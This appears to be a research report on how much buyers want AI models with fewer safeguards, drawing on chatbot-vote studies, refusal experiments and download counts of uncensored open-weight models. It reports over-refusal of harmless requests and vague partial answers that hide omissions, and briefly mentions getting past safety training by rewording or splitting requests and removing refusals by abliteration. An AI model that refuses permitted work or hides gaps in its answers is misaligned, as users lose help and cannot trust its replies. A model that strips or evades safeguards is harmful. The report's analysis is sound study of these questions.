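# Demand for AI Models with Fewer Safeguards: What Buyers' Choices Show

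## What counts as demand for fewer safeguards and how it is measured

Large language models are programs that produce text or computer code in response to requests. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to them mainly as chatbots, often for a monthly fee, and through APIs, which let a customer's own software send requests to the model. Most providers also add safeguards, meaning anything that stops people from using the model in certain ways, but some customers would rather have fewer of them.

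How many buyers want fewer safeguards, and how badly they want them, matters well beyond those buyers. If buyers reliably move to whichever provider restricts them least, a company that keeps its safeguards loses sales, and its rivals have a reason to drop theirs. If buyers complain but stay, the pressure is much weaker. Complaints alone can't distinguish these cases, and buyers' choices can do so only partly, because people have many reasons for choosing one AI model over another and "fewer safeguards" covers several quite different wishes.

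### Refusals, filters and contract terms

Developers build some safeguards into the model itself. After training it on a very large body of text, they train it further with human ratings of its answers and sample attempts at misuse, so that it learns to decline certain requests. Declining a request is called a refusal, and declining a legitimate, harmless one is called an over-refusal, as when a model refuses to tell a programmer how to "kill" a running process. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, nearly all state-of-the-art models are trained against misuse, but people still get past this training, for instance by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

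A misuse filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic runs such filters on its own servers, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that providers apply while a model is running. Google, which resells Anthropic's model Claude through its cloud service, adds its own check of requests for images of child sexual abuse before they reach Claude. A blocked answer may look much like a trained refusal to the customer, but the provider can loosen a filter without retraining the model and has to pay for the extra computing the filter uses.

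Usage limits are contract terms that forbid certain uses, whether or not the model would refuse the request. Anthropic's usage policy covers more than ten categories of harm, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and interference with elections. A customer can object to a usage limit on principle without planning to do what it forbids.

Filters and usage limits work best while the provider keeps the model on its own machines. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) are public. Users can retrain it to remove any refusals its developer trained into it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, points out that they can trivially disable filters outside the model. An uncensored model is one that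 someone has altered so that it seldom refuses. Choosing one means giving up some capability, but not a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the Singapore document, in August, put the gap at several months.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the added expense, lower quality or lost sales a developer accepts to make an AI system safe. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* dates the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the page *alignment tax* on the discussion forum LessWrong, nobody has a reason to release the unsafe version if the tax is zero, while a total tax makes the safe version useless and leaves a choice between an unsafe system and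 none. Real systems are generally expected to fall somewhere in between.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay in circulation by January 2023. Development taxes are the money and effort spent on safety work. Time-to-deployment taxes are the delay before release. Performance taxes are any loss in the finished product's performance caused by that work, and Leike included refusals of legitimate requests among them. A safeguard that costs nothing to build and delays nothing could therefore still reduce sales, because buyers who dislike it go elsewhere. Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, especially with API customers, who can easily switch providers.

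Leike's example of safeguards putting a product at a disadvantage was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative restrictions that interfered with some legitimate work. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike cautioned that this was "only correlation", because the products differed in several other respects. He also gave an example of alignment work making a product more attractive. OpenAI used human ratings to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. Human judges preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model without this training that was more than a hundred times its size, so for most customers the training made the product better. But the comparison left out content restrictions, so it doesn't show whether refusals reduce sales.

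### Four things a buyer may want

Buyers presumably most often want fewer refusals of harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a security engineer's request for help testing her own company's network. Providers largely want this too. They can meet this demand by making their safeguards more accurate, without allowing anything they meant to block, so sales lost to over-refusal result more from inaccurate safeguards than from having safeguards at all.

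More accurate safeguards would not satisfy demand for disputed but legal content, because the provider already understands the requests and has a rule against them. Erotica is the standard example. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would start to allow it for adults. *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator*, an essay by the consultancy The Decision Lab, interprets the change as a sign that AI executives expect looser rules to bring in business. A company can satisfy this demand by changing its rules, and whether it should depends on taste, reputation and risk to vulnerable users.

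Some people want help with harmful acts, such as fraud or making a weapon. A provider that loses these customers loses revenue, but its safeguard has worked as intended. Any figure for "business lost to safeguards" that counts these people along with the nurse needs to be interpreted carefully.

Other buyers want control over the rules. They may accept what the vendor forbids today but object to the vendor making that decision and being able to change it later. A bank, a hospital or a defence ministry might take this view while imposing stricter rules on its own staff than the vendor would. Counting refusals does not measure this kind of demand.

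None of these is demand for a model with bad goals of its own. Many researchers call an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it has safeguards. By that standard even the fraudster wants an aligned model, one that will try to help with the fraud and won't deceive its user or pursue its own goals. Preventing that behavior in a very capable model may slow training or weaken performance. Demand for fewer refusals is at most indirect evidence of how much, and only to the extent that the methods that give a model good goals also make it refuse more, or that lost sales leave a developer with less money and time for that work.

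### Stated and revealed preference

The easy way to measure what buyers want is to ask them. Economists call the answers stated preferences, as opposed to revealed preferences, which people show by their choices. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 users of AI chatbots in late 2025 and found that their two most common frustrations were content filtering and made-up facts. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, gave its content policy as a distinctive reason for choosing it. This is decent evidence that filtering irritates users, but the respondents came largely from technology forums, and people may put up with something that annoys them for years.

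Stated views on refusals also shift easily. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had people rate different kinds of chatbot response. Flat refusals were rated worst, and partial answers lowered ratings the least compared with full compliance. The kind of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's judgments of what a chatbot *should* do, while the user's intent accounted for about 0.04%. If opinions on the right policy depend that heavily on the answer people are shown, a poll on safeguards will partly reflect the pollster's choice of examples.

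Some experiments fall between asking people what they want and observing what they buy. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI models and then bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers picked one model at random. Anyone who had bid at least what that model cost to provide got access at that cost, and anyone who had bid less got nothing. Since a bid could not change the price, participants had no reason to bid less than the subscription was worth to them, and bidding more risked overpaying. Their best strategy was to bid their true maximum. This maximum is a buyer's willingness to pay, the most money he or she would give up to get a feature or be rid of one.

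### Votes, downloads, prices, churn and contracts

Outside experiments, researchers have to rely on records of what buyers do. The cleanest of these are blind votes. On Chatbot Arena, a free public website, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, which, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, keeps a model's reputation from influencing the choice. A vote can therefore isolate how much people dislike a refusal as an answer. It doesn't show how much they would pay to avoid one, because the site is free, though Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, treats the votes as revealed preference and estimates market demand from them. Voting also doesn't commit anyone to switching, so someone who votes against a refusal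 may go straight back to the same company's chatbot.

Download counts are a plentiful, public measure of interest in open-weight models, including uncensored ones. But they don't count individual people, so a program that downloads the same file every night can look like many users. They also don't show whether anyone ran the model more than once. And because the files are free, a download doesn't show that the person would have paid anything for the model.

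Prices are a better measure of how much buyers value having fewer safeguards. If people pay more for a service that advertises unrestricted answers than for an otherwise similar restricted one, the difference is a rough measure of what the freedom is worth to them, though it is hard to find services that are otherwise similar. Price changes also help show how sensitive buyers are to price, which researchers need to know to express a dislike of safeguards in dollars. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the short-run price elasticity in the market for language models is just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%.

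Churn, the customers who cancel or stop using a service in a given period, is the measure closest to what developers fear. Providers know their own churn but seldom publish it. When cancellations rise after a provider adds a filter, something else has often changed in the same month, such as the price or a competitor's product, so the filter may not be the cause. Churn can also understate lost use, because people with several AI services can send the requests one chatbot refuses to another without cancelling. Of the 170 active users who gave Awan and colleagues complete data on how many AI services they used, 82% used two or more. The Decision Lab argues that loose rules may win users quickly and lose them later, as people tire of products that make them feel bad. Its evidence is a weak analogy with social media, but subscriber counts from the first three months could not refute the claim.

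Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured an early stage of leaving: whether users write again after a chatbot refuses their first request. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment. In two large public collections of chatbot conversations, he compared people who met a refusal in the first reply with people who made very similar requests and got an answer. He had enough data for a precise estimate for 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal cut the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six he detected no clear effect.

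For one model, Koala-13b, users who met a refusal were 21 points less likely to write again than users who did not. The gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, once Kireyev compared similar requests. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, so the raw comparison overstates the effect of a refusal. That effect also depends on who is asking. For the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and by 2.9 in a pool weighted towards risky requests. Writing again does not necessarily mean a user was satisfied. In the GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Kireyev measured whether people dropped out of a conversation, not whether they later cancelled.

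Contracts are the best evidence of buyers' wish for control, because the terms are in writing. A buyer that walks away when the vendor refuses to remove a usage limit shows that it would rather lose the deal than accept the limit. But most contracts are confidential, and each one combines usage limits with price, security and support, so an outsider can rarely tell which clause decided the deal. A very large customer may also be the only one of its kind, in which case its contract supports few generalisations about other buyers.

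### Putting a price on refusals

A simple model from economics shows what a researcher would need in order to turn such choices into money. Suppose each service has a utility for a given buyer, a score for how attractive it is, and the buyer picks the service with the highest score:

utility = quality − β × price − γ × share of requests refused + noise

Price is in dollars a month, and the share refused is the percentage of the buyer's own requests that the model refuses. The noise term stands for everything about the choice that the researcher cannot see. Each extra dollar of price lowers the score by β, and each extra percentage point of refusals lowers it by γ. A price cut of γ/β dollars a month therefore makes up for one more point of refusals, so γ/β is the buyer's willingness to pay to avoid that point.

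The numbers in this example are invented. Let β be 0.10 and γ be 0.05, so avoiding one percentage point of refusals is worth $0.50 a month. Two users each choose between a strict service and an equally priced rival that never refuses. The strict service would refuse 1% of the first user's requests, which are mostly recipes and emails, and 10% of the second user's, which are about computer security. If the noise follows the usual logit form, the chance of choosing the strict service is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its utility minus the rival's, before noise. If the two services are equal in quality, d is −0.05 for the first user and −0.5 for the second.

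| Invented example | User with 1% refused | User with 10% refused |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of having no refusals, per month | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Chance of choosing the strict service, equal quality | 49% | 38% |
| Same, if the strict service is better by an amount worth $3 a month | 56% | 45% |

With the $3 quality advantage and no refusals, either user would choose the strict service 57% of the time. Suppose that 95 customers in 100 resemble the first user and five resemble the second. The strict service would then lose fewer than two customers in 100 overall because of refusals, but about 12 in 100 among people like the security specialist. The two users dislike each refusal equally and differ only in how often they get one. An average over all customers would hide nearly all of the effect of refusals on people like the second user.

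To estimate β and γ from real choices, a researcher needs prices and refusal rates that vary independently of quality and of each other. This seldom happens in the market, because a company that releases a new model usually changes its abilities, price and refusals on the same day. An experimenter can create this variation. Zou (2026) did so for privacy in June 2026, in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, using hypothetical plans and the same division of coefficients to value freedom from human review of one's chats at $11.20 a month.

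The formula also gives every refusal the same weight, although a single one halfway through an urgent job might make someone leave. It takes the share of requests refused as given, but people learn what a model will not do and stop asking, so the measured share falls while the annoyance remains. γ can be negative for some buyers, since a parent, or a firm putting a chatbot in front of its own customers, may pay extra for a model that refuses more. The formula leaves out usage limits because they can restrict a buyer who never sees a refusal. A term for control over the rules would need its own weight.

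### Other reasons for the same choice

Someone may pick a less restricted model for at least five reasons other than wanting fewer safeguards. The most obvious is price. An open-weight model is free to download, and a student may run an uncensored one because they can't afford a subscription.

Demand for privacy is harder to separate from demand for fewer safeguards, because the same product often offers both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists privacy among the advantages of open weights, since people who run a model on their own device don't have to send their data to anyone. The wish for privacy also overlaps with the wish for erotic or otherwise embarrassing content. A person writing explicit fiction may choose a local model because the big chatbots refuse or because they would keep a record, and the download doesn't show which reason applied.

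The ability to run offline is itself useful to a ship's crew or a laboratory that keeps its computers off the internet. A downloaded copy is also permanent. The report calls this a danger because a developer cannot recall a model that proves harmful, but for a buyer it means that no vendor can withdraw the product or change how it behaves.

Differences in model quality can bias the estimate in either direction. If the most capable models also have the strictest safeguards, buyers will choose them for their capability, and safeguards will look popular when buyers are only tolerating them. If a lightly restricted product is better at something, as Midjourney may have been at producing attractive pictures, its success will look like demand for fewer restrictions. Customisation also complicates the estimate, since developers often choose open weights to adapt a model to a language or a trade,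 and may not have considered refusals at all.

Curiosity is the confound most specific to this subject. When a model will supposedly answer anything, many people will try it once with the most outrageous question they can think of, just to see whether it does. Kireyev warns that the users in both of his collections lean towards enthusiasts and testers, and advises against applying his figures to ordinary consumer products. First-time use is therefore weak evidence of demand, much weaker than a subscription that someone renews after the novelty has worn off.

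## Blind votes between chatbot answers with and without refusals

Most public blind votes between chatbot answers come from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes in total. According to a talk on the conference site AI Engineer (2026), users had cast over 5.5 million votes on text answers since 2023.

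Visitors to the site vote between answers from unnamed models, and the site turns their votes into a public ranking that developers often cite. A model that loses votes by refusing may therefore get its developer less publicity, even if no customer leaves. To learn about safeguards from these votes, a researcher has to find the comparisons in which at least one model refused.

### How refusals fared

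Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed a public release of 57,477 comparisons. He kept the 49,938 in which the visitor had made a single request, because longer conversations might include attempts to talk a model out of its refusal. The votes involve models from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are several generations older than those now on sale.

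Pasch trained RoBERTa-Large, a small language model, to sort nearly 100,000 answers, which were too many to read by hand. To get training examples, he searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", took 1,750 of the pairs he found, and labelled all 3,500 answers in them. He separated ethical refusals, where the chatbot declines because the request is illegal, harmful or improper, from technical ones, where it lacks some ability or information, such as live prices. Only ethical refusals are safeguards. He gave separate labels to disclaimers, where the chatbot states a concern or limitation but still helps. After training, RoBERTa-Large sorted 88% of a held-back test set correctly.

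| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

Normal answers won only 36% of their votes because many votes were ties. If two equally good models tie in 31% of their comparisons, each would win about 34.5%. Of the votes that weren't ties, normal answers won 52%, technical refusals 26% and ethical refusals 14%.

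Ethical refusals tied more often than any other kind of answer, presumably in many cases because both models had refused the same request. In comparisons with a normal answer, which exclude those cases, ethical refusals won just 4% of the time.

The classifier's mistakes probably make this penalty look too small. Normal answers are so common that if the classifier mislabeled one in a hundred of them as ethical refusals, the mislabeled answers would make up about a third of that category. They would also win far more often than real refusals do, raising the category's win rate.

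Refusals are usually short, and strict models may be worse in other ways, so Pasch also ran a regression that held constant which models were answering, the length of both answers and how closely each answer matched the request. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical one by 21.

Pasch suggests that people punish ethical refusals more because they accept a missing ability as a fact about the machine but take a moral objection as a judgment of themselves. That may well be right, but we can't tell from the votes, because the two kinds of refusal follow different requests. Voters may have been harsher on ethical refusals because the other answer gave them more. When one model declined to write a rude joke, the other could simply write it, but if one had no access to today's gold price, the other often had none either and could only guess.

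### Sensitive requests and softer wording

Pasch ran the requests behind the 2,655 ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text about violence, hate, sex, self-harm and illegal activity. It flagged only 30% of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. An unflagged request can still be harmful, but the chatbots were probably overcautious in refusing many of these.

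Refusals won 7% of votes and lost 55% on unflagged requests, compared with 11% won and 43% lost on flagged ones. They did better still on requests flagged for illegal activity, winning 15% and losing 34%. Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the reason is obvious.

Another explanation is that when one model refused to help with a crime, the other probably often refused too. Of the votes on illegal-activity requests, 51% were ties. When both models refuse, neither can lose to an answer that helps, and one may even win. Pasch's figures by topic don't separate these pairs from the rest, so voters may be less tolerant of refusals than the figures suggest. Even without adjusting for this, refusals on illegal-activity requests lost more than twice as often as they won.

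Refusals did worst on requests flagged as sexual or violent, winning 5% of votes and losing 57% in each category. This would fit strong demand for disputed but legal content. However, the identical figures could be a copying error, since one category covers 42 refusals and the other 234. In the smaller category, 5% is also only two votes.

Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer or more closely matched the subject of the request. An extra standard deviation (a common unit of spread) of length went with a win rate 9 points higher, and an extra standard deviation of similarity to the subject went with one 1.6 points higher. That standard deviation of length appears to be based on all answers, so it would be a large increase for a refusal of a sentence or two. Longer refusals may have won votes because they contained something useful, such as a legal alternative.

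Kireyev found a similar pattern when measuring whether users write again after a refusal. With a GPT-4 version from November 2023, short refusals cut the share who wrote again by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. Better-written refusals therefore seem to reduce the loss of users without eliminating it.

Developers have been slow to act on this. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the models justified their refusals mainly by calling the request wrong or harmful, and less often by citing a company rule or their own limits. They softened refusals mainly by offering safer alternatives and did little to spare the user's feelings. If Pasch is right about why ethical refusals lose so badly, newer models should still cause much of the same irritation.

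### Assigning the refusals at random

In the Arena votes, the requests that models refuse differ from the ones they answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* avoided this problem with an experiment that controlled who got which answer. In it, 480 people in the United States each rated eight answers, for 3,840 ratings in all. The questions covered helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again, among other things.

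Each request sounded neutral and came with a motive for the participant to adopt. Someone asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or a person looking for jokes to turn into insults. Every participant played both benign and malicious parts. The researchers had written the answers in advance with GPT-4o, in five forms:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
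- a refusal that pointed to a safer topic
- a vague partial answer
- a full answer

Participants preferred full answers even when they played a malicious user. They also resented refusals more in that role than when they played a benign user, whose request was refused by mistake. A provider that judges its safeguards by customer satisfaction may therefore give a lower score to a safeguard that correctly refuses malicious users than to one that mistakenly refuses benign ones.

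Partial answers lowered every positive measure, including willingness to return, by less than half as much as flat refusals did. But they were deliberately vague and didn't tell users that anything was missing. A participant with no real use for the information might never notice, while someone who needed an exact dose or a working command would find out quickly and might then trust the product less. Pasch's ethical disclaimers are a more honest compromise between keeping the safeguard and keeping the customer, since they state the concern and then help at least in part. They won 27% of votes against normal answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals.

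The experiment also has weaknesses. Participants were playing roles, and the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took them. They saw one prepared answer to each request and couldn't argue, rephrase or go elsewhere. Their ratings are also stated preferences, whereas a vote is at least a choice. Still, the two studies have quite different weaknesses, and in both, people liked full answers best, partly helpful answers next, and flat refusals least.

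### AI judges are kinder to refusals

Developers can't have people judge every answer during training, so they often use another AI model as the judge. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same Arena comparisons to two such judges, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% with people.

Much of that gap comes from ties. People called 41% of the comparisons involving an ethical refusal a tie, while GPT-4o did so in 19% and Llama in 15%. A judge that picks a winner between two refusals has to give one of them a win. Counting each tie as half a win is a rough way to correct for this:

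| Score with a tie counted as half a win | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34% | 28.5% |

By this count, the AI judges still rate ethical refusals more favorably than people do, but the gaps are 12 and 6 points, rather than the 23 and 19 in the raw win rates. They rate technical refusals no more favorably than people do. That supports Pasch's explanation that developers train models to favor caution about harm, and that the models then favor it when judging other models' answers. In his regressions, too, ethical refusals lower the win rate more with people (32 points) than with Llama (23) or GPT-4o (12).

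A developer that relies on such judges will therefore underestimate how much refusals annoy its users. Training can also favor the wrong sort of refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* tested six models that score answers, most of them reward models, which supply the scores used in training. The models often ranked partial answers last, and several ranked flat refusals first when the user's motive was malicious. The nine chatbots in the same study seldom gave partial answers. Some of the penalty for refusals in Pasch's votes may thus come from how developers train models to refuse, and developers could reduce it without allowing anything they now prohibit.

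### Room for weaker models

If voters mark down refusals this heavily, a weaker model that answers everything should win some votes from a stronger model that refuses more. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) examined this with Arena data in *User preferences for large language model refusals*. They modeled whether a user makes a safe or a risky request and which chatbot's answer the user then prefers, given that some chatbots may refuse. They used this model to estimate how moderation rules affect market shares.

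Proprietary models refused more often than open ones, but they gave better answers and held larger market shares. Their refusals let weaker open models compete for risky requests, which made the market less concentrated. If every developer had to follow the same moderation rules, the proprietary models could gain share. The London School of Economics lists the paper with only an abstract, which gives no estimates, so the size of these effects is unknown.

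A hypothetical example shows how refusals can lower a model's win rate. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one in 70% of comparisons when both answer. One request in ten is risky, and the strong model refuses half of these, while the weak model answers every request. If the strong model wins only 10% of the comparisons in which it refuses, it wins 40% of the comparisons on risky requests and 67% overall.

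Suppose a regulator now imposes one rule on both models. If both must answer everything, the strong model wins 70% of all comparisons. If both must refuse the same half of the risky requests, and voters split evenly between two refusals, it wins 60% of the risky comparisons and 69% of all comparisons. The strong model gains under either rule because the weak one loses its only advantage.

A strict developer would therefore have a commercial reason, besides any concern for safety, to favor rules that apply to every developer. But the "market" here consists of votes on a free website. The result also depends on the rule applying to the weak model too, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

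Judging by the abstract, strict models lost some choices on risky requests but kept the larger share overall. This suggests that better answers outweighed the refusals in this data.

### From a vote penalty to lost business

How much a refusal costs a developer depends on how often its model refuses. In Pasch's data a normal answer wins 36% of the time and an ethical refusal 8%, a penalty of 28 points. If a model refuses a share *r* of requests and gives normal answers to the rest, then

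overall win rate = 36% × (1 − *r*) + 8% × *r* = 36% − 28 points × *r*

A model that refuses 1% of requests loses 0.28 points. The loss is 5.6 points for a user who has 20% of their requests refused.

Current refusal rates on ordinary subjects can be very low. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of 610 mental-health conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused 10, Claude Fable 5 refused 3, and the other models refused none.

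| Share of requests refused | Where the share comes from | Loss in win rate | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Claude Fable 5, mental-health conversations | 0.14 points | 35.9% |
| 1% | Invented | 0.28 points | 35.7% |
| 1.6% | Claude Opus 5, mental-health conversations | 0.45 points | 35.6% |
| 2.7% | Ethical refusals in Pasch's data | 0.74 points | 35.3% |
| 20% | Invented | 5.6 points | 30.4% |

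The calculation applies a penalty measured on old models to the refusal rates of new ones, so the table gives orders of magnitude at best. The penalty is also measured against the average rival, which sometimes refused too. Against a rival that always answers, the penalty is closer to 32 points, and the losses in the 1% and 20% cases rise to 0.32 and 6.4 points.

Better answers elsewhere can make up for these losses. A model that refuses 1% of requests needs to win 36.3% of its other comparisons, instead of 36%, to restore its original win rate. If it refuses 20%, it needs to win 43%. A strong developer can easily achieve the smaller increase, but the larger one requires a clear lead in quality.

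Refusals also probably affect some users more than others. Most of Claude Opus 5's refusals in *HealthBench-Psych* were of questions about psychiatric medication and requests written as if by a clinician about a patient. A psychiatrist could therefore get many more refusals than the 1.6% average suggests. Biologists may be in a similar position. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond to 141 research prompts.

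### Why a lost vote is not a lost customer

Arena's side-by-side display probably makes the penalty for refusing larger than it would be in a product that shows one answer. Arena voters see the refusal next to another model's response, while someone using a single chatbot sees only the refusal and may assume that every chatbot would have refused.

Many visitors are also probing the models, and they may not represent chatbot users in general, as Pasch acknowledges. Someone testing which model gives in will vote for the one that does. Such visitors raise both the number of refusals and the penalty for each. But votes don't measure how strongly people feel, so a security engineer who would cancel a contract over a refusal counts the same as a bored student.

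*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses about 136,000 Arena votes from April to July 2025, covering 53 models. No published study appears to have sorted these votes by whether a chatbot refused. Repeating Pasch's count on these newer votes still wouldn't separate testers from people with work to do, because the voters are anonymous and the only clue to who they are is the language of the request.

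There is some evidence that refusals put off fewer users as models changed. Kireyev estimated the effect for three versions of GPT-4, released in March 2023, November 2023 and January 2024. A refusal cut the share of users who wrote again by 17.4, 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points respectively. Better refusals could explain the decline, but so could a change in who used the service or what they asked for. The latest version studied is also much older than current models.

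Changing providers takes more effort than voting, since a customer may have to move saved work, learn another product or persuade an employer to approve it. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study of usage around three model releases, found that people take up improved models quickly and that demand settles within a few weeks. So customers do switch for a better model, but the study didn't test whether they switch because of refusals. It also suggests that demand for a model may persist because of its brand or how well it works with particular coding tools, which voters can't see in a blind comparison.

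## Downloads of uncensored open-weight models

People who dislike refusals can download an open-weight model that someone else has altered to refuse less and run it on their own computer. A common way to make such a model is abliteration, which edits the parameters that produce refusals and is meant to leave the rest of the model unchanged. Most uncensored models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models and download them for free.

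Downloading and running a model takes more effort than voting on Arena, since the user needs several gigabytes of disk space and a fairly good computer. Hugging Face's public download counts might therefore show how many people want fewer refusals enough to make that effort, but the counts are hard to interpret, and some of the largest have little to do with refusals.

### How many uncensored models there are

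*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most recent detailed count. A keyword search of Hugging Face produced 17,727 candidates, and GPT-5 sorted them and removed about 30% as false matches. The rest dated from January 2024 to early March 2026 and included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

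*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 models, using a classifier trained on a small set of labelled examples to identify others from their descriptions, base models and training data. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

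| Source | Counted up to | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching terms such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies | 8,164 |
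| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |

Copies explain much of the difference. Of the models that Lin and colleagues found, 8,647 were compressed versions of others, which leaves about 2,950. NPR's figure probably includes copies too. 10a Labs found only 3,471 originals made by any method. If new ones kept appearing at the pace of early 2026, there would have been roughly 4,400 by the end of May.

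The definitions also differ. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards to remove. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which would also match a model made for text adventures. 10a Labs' originals and copies add up to 11,635, almost exactly the total in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, but this is a coincidence, because the two studies counted different things over different periods. These sources support only a rough estimate of a few thousand distinct models, most of them in several versions.

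The altered models refuse much less. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them and to five unaltered models. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The 20 altered models were mostly the larger and newer ones in each family, so the result may not hold for the models people download most. Lin and colleagues found a smaller gap with 55 harmful requests. Their sample of uncensored models answered 69% and the other models 23%, though the researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer.

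### What a download count records

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files in a repository as a download, including requests for information about a file that don't fetch the file itself. It also counts repeat downloads by the same person.

Software adds many more downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the site's download history, gives the example of a popular program whose automatic tests keep fetching a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses. Compressed models can also be overcounted, because one repository often holds the same model at several levels of compression. Hugging Face counts each file, so a user who copies the whole repository adds several downloads at once, although most people take only one file.

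Counts can also be too low. Lambert and Brand point out in *The ATOM Report* (2026) that a company may download a model once and then serve all its customers from that copy. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues found were also on other sites, where Hugging Face can't count downloads. Users on Hugging Face's forum have also reported that some all-time counts went down (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*).

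The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads between them, with no figures for 837 of the 8,608. To turn that into people, one would need to know what share of the downloads was automatic and how often each person downloaded something:

people = downloads × (1 − automatic share) ÷ downloads per person

Nobody has published either number for uncensored models, so the assumptions below are invented.

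| Automatic share | Downloads per person | People |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 11.5 million |
| 50% | 10 | 2.2 million |
| 90% | 20 | 0.2 million |

None of these assumptions is absurd, yet the highest result is more than 50 times the lowest. The formula also leaves out people who got a model from another site or used someone else's copy.

### The most popular "uncensored" models

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. But only 7.9% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so over nine in ten were below the average. The ten most downloaded models accounted for 85 million, or 47% of the total.

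| Models in the top ten | Downloads | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of Mistral 7B | 42.5 million | General-purpose models from the French company Mistral |
| Three sizes of GPT-Neo | 24.2 million | Early open research models |
| Zephyr 7B β | 6.9 million | General-purpose chatbot |
| GPT-J 6B | 5.9 million | Early open research model |
| Pygmalion 6B | 3.0 million | Role-play chatbot |
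| StarChat β | 2.6 million | Coding assistant |

Most of these people were probably not looking for an uncensored model. The most popular of the ten, with 20 million downloads, is the basic version of Mistral 7B, which developers use to build their own models. GPT-Neo and GPT-J date from 2021, before developers routinely trained models to refuse. Zephyr's developers left safety examples out of its training because they found that the model performed better without them (Young, 2025, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*).

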